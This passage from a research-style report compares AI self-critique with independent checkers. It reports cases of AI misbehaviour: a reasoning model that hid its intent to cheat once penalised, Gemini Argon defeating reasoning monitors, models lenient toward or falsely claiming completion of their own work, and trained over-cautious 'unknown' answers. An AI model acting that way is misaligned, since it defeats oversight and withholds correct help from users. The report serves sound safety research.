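O'Shei argues that self-assessment gives up independence in return for context. If a user has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is legitimate, the same model assesses the request with the persuasive conversation still in its context. A small external classifier may understand less, but the user hasn't been working to persuade it. Self-assessment can succeed in such a case only if asking whether the request was safe, rather than how to help, is enough for Claude to see through the deception.

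Leniency is a serious concern here because Khullar and colleagues found it when models rated an action in the conversation where it occurred, and self-assessment must run in the same conversation to use the cache. But Claude mostly assesses the user's request rather than its own action, and Anthropic has trained it for the task. Both could reduce the leniency. The most direct test would compare the cached assessment with one by the same model in a new conversation, using only cases in which Claude complied.

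Anthropic acknowledges, according to Business Today, that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to get around its safeguards. The self-assessment currently flags conversations for later review without blocking them. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested it as a real-time block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 percent. Attackers who are blocked know to try again, while those who are silently flagged don't know they have been caught, so the same assessment can be more useful for finding persistent offenders than for stopping them at the first attempt.

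A flag raised after the reply has reached the user can help Anthropic close an account or improve its classifiers, but it can't take back the answer, so the company still relies on real-time safeguards. Anthropic says it accepts more false positives from Fable 5's blocking classifiers in exchange for a wider safety margin, and that it uses them alongside offline monitoring.

Seeing a whole conversation also doesn't help when the harm is spread over several. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi explains that attackers can divide an operation into requests that each look harmless, and cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which several AI agents shared the work. If Claude judges every conversation harmless, there are no flags for the nightly process to group. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of a separate system for business customers that looks for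 patterns across many requests. When it detects a risk, it sends the customer's own security team a report identifying the suspicious conversations.

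## Can training make a model's self-critique more reliable?

Anthropic trained Claude to write its self-assessments, but most of the loops described so far prompt an ordinary model, so the critic is only as good as that model's existing ability to criticise. Constitutional AI doesn't improve the critic either, because its training data contain the revisions without the critiques. Bell and colleagues tried to train the critic as well in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, the November 2026 successor to Reflect.

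### Training the draft, the critique and the revision together

In one response, a Reflect-Reasoning model drafts an answer, gives brief reasons for a decision to KEEP or REVISE it, and after REVISE adds a critique and a new answer. In one example, the model's draft only refuses to help with separatist activities. In its critique, the model approves of the refusal but notes that the draft offers no lawful way to argue for the cause. In the revision, it still refuses but suggests community forums and educational campaigns.

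Bell and colleagues trained five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used 125 principles for training, such as "generate responses that are friendly", and kept 16 others for the final test. Each training prompt came with a new random selection of 8 to 15 principles, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising a fixed list.

In the first, supervised phase, each model wrote its own drafts, and a stronger model, GPT-4.1, decided whether to keep them and wrote the critiques and revisions. The researchers used this keep-or-revise decision instead of Reflect's scores from 1 to 5 because scores are hard to calibrate in this setting. They discarded KEEP examples until two thirds of the training examples were revisions, to encourage the models to try revising. Fine-tuning on these examples mainly taught the models the format.

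The second phase used reinforcement learning to improve the content. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, a GPT-family judge compared them, and a program combined six scores into a weighted reward.

| Part of the reward | Score before weighting |
|---|---|
| Draft | +1 if the judge prefers it to the original model's answer, 0 for a tie, −1 if it loses |
| Revision | +1 if the judge prefers it to the model's own draft, 0 for a tie or a KEEP, a penalty if it loses |
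| Both | +2 if the draft and the revision both win |
| Rank | From +1 for the best final answer in the group to −1 for the worst |
| Format | 0 to 1 for following the required structure |
| Length | 0 up to 512 tokens, then falling gradually to −1 |

Rewarding the first draft as well as the revision prevents the model from deliberately writing bad drafts that are easy to improve.

The reward also discourages KEEP. Suppose a revision of a sound draft wins half of its comparisons, ties a quarter and loses a quarter. Even if each loss subtracts a full point, revising scores 0.25 points on average, plus a chance at the bonus for winning twice, while KEEP scores nothing. The judge decides only which of two answers follows the principles better, not whether the draft broke a principle.

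This probably explains why the trained models almost always revise. Four of them revised an average of 97 percent of their drafts across the evaluation sets, compared with 57 percent when the original models followed a prompted version of Reflect. Qwen 3.8 27B went from 21 percent to 100 percent. Training made the models better at revising, but it nearly eliminated the decision about whether to revise, which is supposed to protect sound answers.

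### How much better the trained models did

On the 16 unseen principles, the trained models won 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons against the original models with the principles in the system prompt. Against the original models running prompted self-critique, they won 66.8 to 86.9 percent. Ties count as half a win. Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different model family than the judge used in training, judged these tests.

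The trained models could have won because they revised more often or because they revised better. To separate the two, Bell and colleagues also looked at only the prompts where both methods revised. They then measured serious violations separately by having the judge score each answer on each principle, as in their first paper. All figures in the table compare the trained model with prompted self-critique.

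| Model | Win rate | Win rate when both revised | Cases where both revised | Change in violation rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 55.0% | 271 | −3.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 58.6% | 70 | −3.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.2% | 64.6% | 158 | +0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 76.9% | 469 | −2.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.9% | 289 | −5.4 |

Mistral and Tulu clearly learned to revise better. For the two Olmo models, the advantage when both methods revised is small enough to be due to chance, so most of their gain may come from revising more often.

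Qwen's results show why a win rate is a poor substitute for a violation rate. Its answers beat those from prompted self-critique in 82 percent of comparisons but broke principles about as often (the 0.3-point increase is within the range of chance). A judge can prefer an answer because it is slightly friendlier or more thorough, even when neither answer breaks a rule. Compared with the system prompt alone, violation rates fell significantly for all five models, by 1.3 to 8.2 points.

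Bell and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with those of 162 people. Where the raters had a clear majority, they preferred the trained model's answer to the one from prompted self-critique in 77 percent of 28 cases. The judge agreed with the majority in only 61 percent of them. Two raters who each chose the trained answer at random 80 percent of the time would agree 68 percent of the time, so the judge's agreement is no better than chance, although 28 cases leave a wide margin of error. Both the judge and the raters favored the trained model overall, but the judge seems unable to tell which particular answers are better. On the same comparisons, the judge gave the trained model a win rate of 84 percent, while individual raters gave it 70 percent.

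The trained models may also have won because their answers were longer. Their final answers averaged 549 tokens, against 273 for prompted self-critique. When Bell and colleagues kept only the cases where both methods revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than the other, Tulu still won 76 percent and Mistral 73 percent, while Olmo 3 7B won 45 percent. The two larger models produced too few such cases to judge whether length mattered.

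The trained models used about 40 percent fewer tokens in total than prompted self-critique, mostly because they didn't need several long prompts. But they wrote 1.8 times as many output tokens, and output usually costs more per token than input.

### Principles from other fields

The training principles were general, so Bell and colleagues also tested the models on professional standards from finance and medicine. The trained models beat prompted self-critique in 57 to 80 percent of comparisons in finance and 60 to 86 percent in medicine. Serious violations fell clearly only for Tulu and Mistral. The other three models changed little, and Qwen broke slightly more principles in finance than with prompted self-critique.

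The results in law were worse. With 12 legal principles, Qwen won only 12 percent of comparisons against prompted self-critique, and with the full list of 53 it won 47 percent. Bell and colleagues left law out of their main results because the large swing made them doubt the judge. People preferred the trained answers in law, but those answers came from a smaller model, so the human ratings don't explain Qwen's results.

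A test of social bias found a more specific problem. The test used BBQ, a set of questions about short scenes involving people from different groups. The scene settles who did something in only half of the questions, and the right answer to the rest is "unknown". The researchers gave the model four principles, including to base its answer on the context and to say "unknown" when the context doesn't determine the answer.

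| Questions answered correctly | Original model | After Reflect-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scene doesn't settle the answer | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| Scene settles the answer | 48.8% | 5.4% |

The trained model almost always answered "unknown", even when the scene identified the person. This cautious answer kept measured bias low but broke the principle about using the context. The model did much the same under a constitution that required choosing people by stereotype, even though those principles forbade "unknown". With no principles in the prompt, it correctly answered 80 percent of the questions that the scene settled, so the constitution seems to cause the "unknown" answers. The training prompts may be one reason, since many came from collections designed to provoke harmful answers, where a cautious answer is usually better.

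### Using the starting model as the judge

A model might improve in the second phase only because it learns the preferences of a stronger judge. To test this, Bell and colleagues repeated the phase for Tulu with the original, untrained Tulu as the judge.

| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Win rate against system prompt | Win rate against prompted self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
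| Both phases, original Tulu as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| Both phases, stronger judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

With the original Tulu as the judge, training produced about two thirds of the gain that it did with the stronger judge. This result fits Bell and colleagues' suggestion that models are better at evaluating whether an answer follows a set of principles than at writing one that does. The setup also avoids some conditions that make self-judges lenient, because the judge sees two answers side by side in a separate prompt and doesn't change as the trained model learns.

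The result doesn't show that a model can train its own critic without help. GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques for the first phase, and Bell and colleagues tested only one model. A judge that misreads a principle would also reward that misreading thousands of times, and a comparison with the original model's answers wouldn't reveal it.

### Fine-tuning that hides faults from the critic

Training can also weaken a critic. After GPT-4.1-mini was fine-tuned on its own revisions, it did worse inside the Reflect loop than the original model, even though Bell and colleagues had included the constitution in half of the training prompts to help it work there.

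By the formula for a round, a model whose first drafts have fewer faults always finishes with fewer faults if the recovery and harm rates stay the same. So if the fine-tuned model finishes with more faults than the original, either its drafts were no better once the constitution was in the prompt, or it had become worse at repairing faults or more likely to spoil sound answers. Suppose the original model breaks a principle in 8 percent of its drafts, and a round repairs 60 percent of those and spoils 0.5 percent of the rest. About 3.7 percent of the final answers are then faulty. If fine-tuning cuts the faulty drafts to 5 percent but the recovery rate drops to 20 percent, about 4.5 percent of the final answers are faulty.

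Bell and colleagues suspect that the self-evaluation passed answers that only sounded compliant, for instance because they mentioned principles by name. They also suggest that the remaining faults may have been subtler, since nearly right answers may be harder for a model to criticise. They did not test either explanation directly, which would require both the original and the fine-tuned model to judge a fixed set of answers with known violations.

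The same habit could mislead an external judge. Bell and colleagues think their judge, GPT-4.1, probably favoured answers that list the principles. If so, part of the fine-tuned model's higher average score comes from naming principles, and the real improvement is smaller.

Unlike this earlier fine-tuning, Reflect-Reasoning trains the critique along with the answer and rewards a revision only when it beats the draft. If a draft merely names the principles, a better revision can earn the reward, provided the judge can detect the improvement.

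### Over-training and small models

Too much training can also make a model's responses worse. Bai and colleagues found that models over-trained in Constitutional AI's reinforcement-learning phase became harsh or repeated stock phrases. A harsh refusal or a formulaic reassurance probably scores well on harmlessness whatever the user asked, so the model learns to give one everywhere.

Small models seem even more fragile. Bai and colleagues used a model with 52 billion parameters, while Zhang (2025) tried the method on Llama 3 8B with about 5,000 synthetic examples. The results appear in a later Stanford student report by Xue Zhang, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*.

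| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| Helpfulness, first turn (out of 10) | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Helpfulness, second turn (out of 10) | 5.3 | 4.3 |

The model became safer, but it lost a full point of helpfulness in the second turn of a conversation. It also collapsed, so that after finishing an answer it would keep wishing the user a great day, with emojis, until it reached the length limit. The 2025 study traced this to the revisions the model had written for its own training. Many of them contained repeated emojis, and training on them strengthened the habit.

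The Stanford project tested a fix that the earlier study had only proposed. It used GPT-4o-mini to remove repeated sentences, emojis and cut-off fragments from about 22,000 of the small model's responses, with instructions not to change a response's meaning or turn a refusal into help. The project did this cleaning once before the supervised phase and again before the model learned from pairs of answers, because a model trained on clean text can still produce repetitive text that contaminates the next phase.

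Training then ran smoothly. By the end, the model favoured the preferred answer in 68 percent of pairs, up from 32 percent early in training. But Xue Zhang reports only these training curves and had not yet measured helpfulness, safety or repetition in the finished model's answers. The curves show that the model learned to prefer certain answers, but it could still end its own answers with repeated farewells.

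Reflect-Reasoning's best results came from Tulu 3 8B, so a model of this size can learn to revise its answers well. But GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques and revisions for the first phase. In the Stanford project, GPT-4o-mini cleaned the text and GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair. These projects are evidence that small models can benefit from a stronger model's help in training, but weak evidence that they can improve through their own critiques alone.

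### Training a model to admit what it did

Another approach is to train for honest reports, even if the behaviour doesn't improve. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe verbalization fine-tuning, a method from the company Scale. The researchers put cues in questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and rewarded models for following the cue even when the cued answer was wrong. Ordinary models learned to follow the cues and wrote reasoning that justified the answer on other grounds. The researchers fine-tuned another group of models to acknowledge in their reasoning when a cue had influenced them.

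All the models learned to exploit the cues. The ordinary models rarely disclosed this in their reasoning, while those with the extra training almost always did, including for kinds of cue that the fine-tuning had not covered. With the extra-trained models, a developer could find the affected answers by reading the reasoning.

This works partly because the researchers planted the cues, so they knew what an honest report should mention and could check for it. A written principle such as "be thoughtful and kind" comes with no planted fact, so a developer who wants to train honest critiques against it first needs reliable labels for the answers. The experiment also tested only whether a model reports what influenced its answer, which is different from recognizing that the answer broke a rule. A model could truthfully report that it followed a professor's opinion and still fail to notice that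 its answer was unkind.

### What happens when a reward reaches the critique

Training can also teach a model to hide what it does. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* (2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor an unreleased reasoning model during coding tasks. The model often stated plainly in its thoughts that it intended to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

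According to its safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning and avoids using their output as a training signal. Mowshowitz adds that Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks. Developers may sometimes be able to train on a model's reasoning without making it much harder to read, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Google DeepMind's alignment team, mentions a framework for working out when.

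Self-critiques are subject to the same pressure. Suppose a model breaks a principle in 100 of every 1,000 answers and reports 80 of them in its critiques. To encourage better answers, a developer adds a reward for critiques that find nothing wrong, and the model then reports only 30 violations per 1,000 answers. It may now break the principle in about 38 answers and report them as often as before, or it may still break it in 100 and fail to report 70. The critiques alone don't show which happened. In the second case, a loop like Reflect, which stops when an answer scores well, would also send those 70 answers to users unrevised.

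It is safer to reward the critic for being right. A developer can have people label a mix of faulty and sound answers, then reward the critic when its verdict matches the label. Anthropic's training for self-assessment is similar but uses a stronger model's verdicts instead of people's. The critic then gets no reward for overlooking or inventing a fault, though it will also learn any mistakes in the labels.

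Reflect-Reasoning, by contrast, gives no reward for a favourable critique. The judge compares only the answers, so a model can't raise its score by declaring a poor draft sound. But the reward also doesn't check whether a critique is accurate. Bell and colleagues warn that the final answers may not be faithful to the reasoning written before them. After training, Qwen's critiques averaged 137 tokens, down from 488 in the prompted version, while its revisions grew from 655 to 1,297. Short critiques can be good, but these numbers would also fit a model that had learned to rewrite every answer at length and treat the critique as a formality. A developer who wants to use the critiques as a record of what was wrong would have to test them separately, on answers not used in training.

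## When is self-critique enough, and when is an independent checker needed?

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a model can reliably correct itself without new information. Some hold that it can't. Others hold that a model can find faults it couldn't avoid, because checking an answer against a written rule is easier than writing an answer that follows the rule.

### The case against self-correction

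In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model doesn't give the right answer the first time if it can find and fix its own mistakes. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions, review their answers and answer again. In a separate run, a program that had the right answers ended the loop as soon as the model was correct, a method some earlier papers had used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

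| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Loop stops at a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The gains in the last column depend on the program having information about when to stop. Without it, the models spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. GPT-3.5 did especially badly on the common-sense questions, probably because the wrong options often looked relevant and it had been prompted to find problems.

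Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains from self-correction came from a weak first prompt. In one of Self-Refine's tests, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that all of them were required, but the feedback prompt asked about missing words. Self-correction raised the share of words included from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, a newer version of GPT-3.5 included 81.8 percent in a single answer, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1 percent. Similarly, a developer who shows the principles only to the critic can credit the critique with a gain that a better first prompt would have produced.

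In a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues argue that Constitutional AI's revisions don't show that a model can improve on its best attempt, because nobody had told the model to avoid harmful content in its first answer. They found no convincing case in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction, except on tasks where checking is unusually easy, such as naming politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. They concluded that models revise well when they have reliable feedback but struggle to produce it themselves. Tools can supply that feedback, and fine-tuning can teach a model to produce it, though often only with more than 100,000 examples.

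Later sceptics make similar arguments about newer systems. In *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's confidence, or the agreement among its answers, measures the state of the model and not whether the answer is true. If training taught the model a mistake, every new answer may repeat it and every review may approve it. Kwon and colleagues, who found that a separate verifier outperformed self-checking for smaller models, also tested two stronger models on 300 questions. When the models checked their own steps, accuracy fell from 85.0 to 82.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7 to 84.3 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. With the separate verifier, accuracy rose to 88.0 and 90.0 percent respectively. Each fall is only about seven questions and could be chance, but it matches the larger experiment.

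### The case for self-critique

The opposing argument rests on the difference between recognising an answer and producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure. Later training on unrelated facts also damaged their ability to name it more than their ability to judge it.

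A model has this advantage only within a limited range of training data. With too little it can neither produce nor check answers, and with enough it can do both. Davidson and colleagues found the same stages in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models when they asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They also found that after further training changed a fact, models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. If principles behave like facts, a model fine-tuned on a changed principle could write by the new version but still approve answers that follow the old one. Putting the current principle in the critique prompt should reduce that risk.

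A written principle also spares the critic the difficult job of writing its own standard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that models usually check a solution against a given standard more easily than they generate a solution. But writing the standard is also a form of generation, and the paper finds that models leave acceptable answers out of the lists they write. So self-critique should work best when someone else has supplied clear criteria. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged whether answers met single written criteria, and 97.2 percent of its verdicts were the same across eight runs. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a judge could misread a criterion the same way every time.

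Supporters also expect the critic to improve with the model. Anthropic's self-assessment tests support this, since the largest model caught far more violations than the smallest. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed the problem in 70 percent of faulty responses without outside feedback, and a small model in 26 percent. Feedback raised these rates to 89 and 53 percent, so the larger model needed less help but still benefited from it. The mistakes a better model still makes may also be harder to find.

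*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for same-model checking. Its system makes ten attempts at a long office task, then gives the same model the attempts, the source files and tools for checking them. In one part of the check, the model investigates claims on which the attempts disagree. In another, it looks for evidence against claims they all share. In one example, three attempts report a company's revenue in dollars, but the model finds in the source file that the figure is in euros. Across five sets of tasks, the system beat a single attempt by 6.4 points when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and by 6.2 when it ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

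Their measurements also support the sceptics' warning that attempts can agree on a wrong answer. In one set of tasks, when all ten of Opus's attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34 percent of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value in 74 percent of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47 percent, so a vote would have kept many errors.

### Why both sides can be right

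The two sides mostly tested different tasks. A critic checking a mathematics solution has to repeat the reasoning that failed the first time, while a critic checking whether an answer is preachy only has to read it. Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning and accepted that models may be able to judge whether a response is inappropriate. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) notes that most evidence on self-checking comes from reasoning, planning and question answering, so it is weaker evidence about written principles. Checking a principle such as "be accurate" is still a reasoning task, because wording alone doesn't reveal a false claim.

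Reflect meets Kamoi and colleagues' objection to Constitutional AI because Bell and colleagues put all the principles in the first prompt. A round of self-critique still cut GPT-4.1-mini's violation rate by more than half on twelve difficult principles. This is good evidence that critique can reduce violations further than a complete first prompt alone, at least when there are many unfamiliar principles to follow.

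The two sides also mean different things by checking without help. VeriHarness uses the same model, but the model opens files and recalculates figures, and sceptics have always accepted that outside evidence helps. The check must be able to contradict what the author believed. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) gives a useful rule: a check must not take its expected result from the work it is checking. Suppose a shop wants a 15 percent discount and a model writes code for 10 percent. If the model bases its test on the code, the test checks for 10 percent and passes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains that such a test inherits the author's assumptions, while a proof checker or a fuzzer (a program that feeds unusual inputs to software until it crashes) uses a different standard.

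A model can understand the requirements and still wrongly report that it has met them. In *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a Phi model's self-review produced exact plans of what it had to do, but the model accepted its own unsupported claim that the work was complete. The paper argues that a second model becomes an independent verifier only if it has a fixed list of required evidence, access to proof from outside or from tools, a permanent record of failed attempts and the power to stop the task from closing.

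### What a recalculation check added to a business agent

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) measured how much such a check contributes to a working product. Dastidar founded and runs Leni, which sells the agent, so this is a vendor's evaluation of its own system. In 400 spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a workbook with a tool that doesn't calculate formulas. LibreOffice then recalculated the workbook, and a small model trained for this job compared the results with the user's request. If the small model found a problem, Opus tried to fix it.

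Opus alone scored 80.25 percent on the public leaderboard, and Leni scored 91.25 percent. Better prompts and the surrounding software accounted for 9.5 of the 11 points. The recalculation check, which ran on 397 tasks, added the other 1.5 points, or six tasks.

| Verdict on the workbook | Workbook was right | Workbook was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 357 | 32 |
| Flagged | 0 | 8 |

The loop flagged 8 of the 40 faulty workbooks, a recall of 20 percent, and repaired six of those eight. It raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks, so its real false-positive rate is probably below about 1 percent. Dastidar calculates that catching every error could add at most eight points, while better repairs could add only half a point.

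The program calculated the formulas, but 32 wrong workbooks passed. Dastidar has not yet sorted these by cause. The small model may have overlooked wrong values, or both models may have misunderstood the request. Recalculation can't detect that a formula answers the wrong question, so even with a deterministic tool, the whole check isn't deterministic when a model has to interpret the output.

When Dastidar had Opus, which had written the workbooks, take over the comparison, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar attributes the drop to Opus making excuses for its own work. This is weak evidence, because each result comes from a single run, and if the two observers were equally good, eight rescues would split at least this unevenly about 29 percent of the time. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the small model hadn't written the workbooks and had special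 training, which partly came from Opus's explanations. To separate the effects of independence and training, Dastidar would need to test another large model that neither wrote the workbooks nor was trained for the task.

Leni uses a different check for questions that contain an invented premise, such as a method that doesn't exist. No program can look up every invented method, so a small trained model breaks the question into claims and accepts or rejects each one. With Opus, the check raised correct rejections from 87 to 97 percent on 100 such questions, and the system rejected none of 100 difficult but legitimate questions. Using the large model for this step lowered correct rejections by 4 to 5 points, which would still leave the system ahead of Opus without the check. Requiring the system to examine the premise seems to help even when the same model does it.

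### Two checks that miss the same things

A second checker helps only with violations that the first one misses. The chance that both miss a violation is the first checker's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the violations the first one missed. The table assumes, for illustration, that each checker misses 20 percent of violations.

| Overlap between the misses | Both miss | Recall if either flag counts | Recall if both must flag |
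|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 96% | 64% |
| Half of one's misses are also the other's | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Complete | 20% | 80% | 80% |

A second checker that flags exactly the same outputs as the first adds nothing. If the developer acts only when both flag an output, the second checker lowers recall unless it catches every error the first one catches.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song measured how much two models' reviews overlap, using the same 150 planted errors as in the earlier experiment with fresh conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, reviewed it in a new conversation, and GPT-5.4 reviewed it separately. In the first run, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Together they found 85 and missed 65. They would have missed about 54 if their misses were independent and 86 if their misses overlapped completely,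 so the actual overlap was well short of complete.

Two Claude reviews together found 64 errors, compared with 85 for the mixed pair. But the mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer. On the pieces with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. The answer key was in Korean and most of Claude's reviews in that run were in English, so the program that matched findings to the key may have missed some of Claude's findings.

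A different model isn't always a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had an F1 score of 24.0 percent when it received the original request, compared with 28.6 percent for Claude in a new conversation. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude on documents but slightly worse on code. In 136 of their 1,995 false alarms, the other models wrongly claimed that a feature or tool they were unfamiliar with didn't exist.

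Repeating the same check many times runs into the same problem. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models a system that returns an answer only after *k* checks have all accepted it. If a check wrongly accepts a share *m* of faulty answers, and two checks' verdicts on faulty answers have correlation *ρ*, then

share of faulty answers that both accept = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

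When *m* is 20 percent, the three rows of the table correspond to correlations of 0, 0.375 and 1. In Song's first run, the correlation between Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses was about 0.31.

Han works through a case where half the answers are right, each check accepts 30 percent of the wrong ones, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After five checks, 99.8 percent of the accepted answers would be right if the checks were independent, but the correlation lowers this to 95.3 percent. After ten checks, the figures are 99.9994 and 98.2 percent. Errors that survive the early checks are the ones the checker tends to miss, so later checks remove fewer of them. If a checker always accepts a certain kind of error, repeating the check will never remove it. Han recommends changing the model family, the source of evidence or the type of checker.

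These figures assume that the checks never reject a right answer. Han shows that if they do, extra checks can eventually make the accepted answers less reliable, because they may remove right answers faster than the remaining wrong ones.

### False alarms when violations are rare

The share of flags that are real depends on how common violations are. If *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *R* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

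share of flags that are real = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the illustrative case from the discussion of self-assessment, 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the checker has a recall of 78 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. In 100,000 conversations, it raises 78 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only about 7 percent of its flags are correct.

A second checker can remove many false alarms if it doesn't share them. Suppose it has the same recall and false-positive rate as the first and reads only the conversations that the first one flagged. If its errors are independent, 61 real flags and 10 false ones remain, so 86 percent are real. If it repeats half of the first checker's false alarms, about 500 false flags remain, and only 11 percent of all remaining flags are real. In both cases it also misses 17 of the 78 harmful conversations that the first checker caught.

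Anthropic looked for rare violations after it discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off for some contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected chats, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises and found no clearly concerning misuse.

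A false-positive rate of 1 percent would have produced about 1.3 million flags. Sonnet 5 flagged about 0.0009 percent of the chats, few enough for people to review. But a checker that flags so few may also miss many harmful chats, and reading the flagged ones can't show how many it missed.

### Using self-critique to choose what an outside checker reads

An external checker may take too much time or compute to run on every answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) describes a gate that selects which of its own answers a model should review again. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, sending only those answers to an external checker. It also suggests that developers who do this report both the wrong answers that were corrected and the right answers that were made wrong.

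Using self-critique to choose which answers an outside checker reads could greatly reduce the checker's reading, but it could also leave many violations undetected. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 answers break a principle, and self-critique flags 80 percent of them along with 10 percent of the sound answers. The outside checker then reads 11,400 answers instead of 100,000. If it recognises 90 percent of the violations it reads, it finds 1,440. It would have found 1,800 by reading everything, but the 400 violations that self-critique passed never reach it.

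The self-critic should therefore flag generously, since a false alarm at this stage adds only one extra check and doesn't change the answer. But flagging too many answers saves the outside checker little work. Samanta and colleagues' most sensitive gate flagged more than two thirds of the right answers, so it would have spared the checker less than a third of its work on those.

A developer should also send the outside checker a random sample of the answers that self-critique passed. In the example, a sample of 2,000 would contain about nine violations. Checking it wouldn't catch the rest, but it would show that the self-critic was missing some and give a rough estimate of how many. The arrangement is a poor defence against someone trying to deceive the model, because a trick that fools the self-critic also keeps the answer away from the outside checker.

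### Choosing a check

The table matches common situations to checks. When several rows apply, a developer should give most weight to rows about serious harm, deception and the model's own motives, because undetected violations matter most there.

| Situation | Suitable check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A program can test the rule, such as a word limit or a banned library | The program decides, and the model revises from its report | In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the strongest models met the requirements at least 98 percent of the time |
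| A tool can supply evidence but not a verdict, such as the source of a figure | A model compares the answer with the evidence, preferably a model trained for the task | Zhang and colleagues gained about six points over one attempt, but Dastidar's check caught only 8 of 40 errors |
| Only judgement can test the rule, violations are common and a miss does little harm | One round of self-critique, with the principles also in the first prompt | Bell and colleagues more than halved GPT-4.1-mini's violation rate on difficult principles |
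| Only judgement can test the rule and violations are rare | Leave the answer alone unless a second check confirms the violation | A round below the break-even level does more harm than good, and most flags may be false |
| A miss would do serious harm | Self-critique plus a capable model from another developer, with a person deciding disputed cases | Song's mixed pair found 85 of 150 errors and two same-model reviews found 64, though reviewer ability may explain the gain |
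| Someone is trying to deceive the model | A trained classifier that can block the answer, with self-assessment for later review | Self-assessment stopped too few attacks when Anthropic tried it as a block, while its classifiers stopped most |
| The model may have its own reason to pass the answer | A separate checker that reads the actions and results, and can stop the task | Khullar and colleagues found models lenient towards their own actions, and *Correct Is Not Governed* found a model accepting an unsupported claim of completion |
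| An outside checker costs too much to run on every answer | Self-critique selects the answers, and the checker also reads a random sample of the rest | The saving follows from the arithmetic, but *Think Again or Think Longer?* leaves the combination untested |

A model may tend to approve its own work without planning to. For example, training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks, and finding a fault keeps the task open. Starting a new conversation removes the model's commitment to what it just wrote, but not the effects of training, which every copy of the model shares. The table therefore recommends a separate checker in this case, one that reads the logs and files instead of the model's summary of them.

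The choice should also depend on how much harm a false alarm could do. In a tutoring app, little is lost if a critic rewrites a few good explanations. In a medical answer, an unnecessary revision could remove a warning or instruction the patient needs, so a flag should go to someone qualified to judge it.

### Auditing a self-critic on known violations

To find out which row of the table a system belongs in, a developer can test its critic on answers with known violations. The procedure below combines methods from several of these studies.

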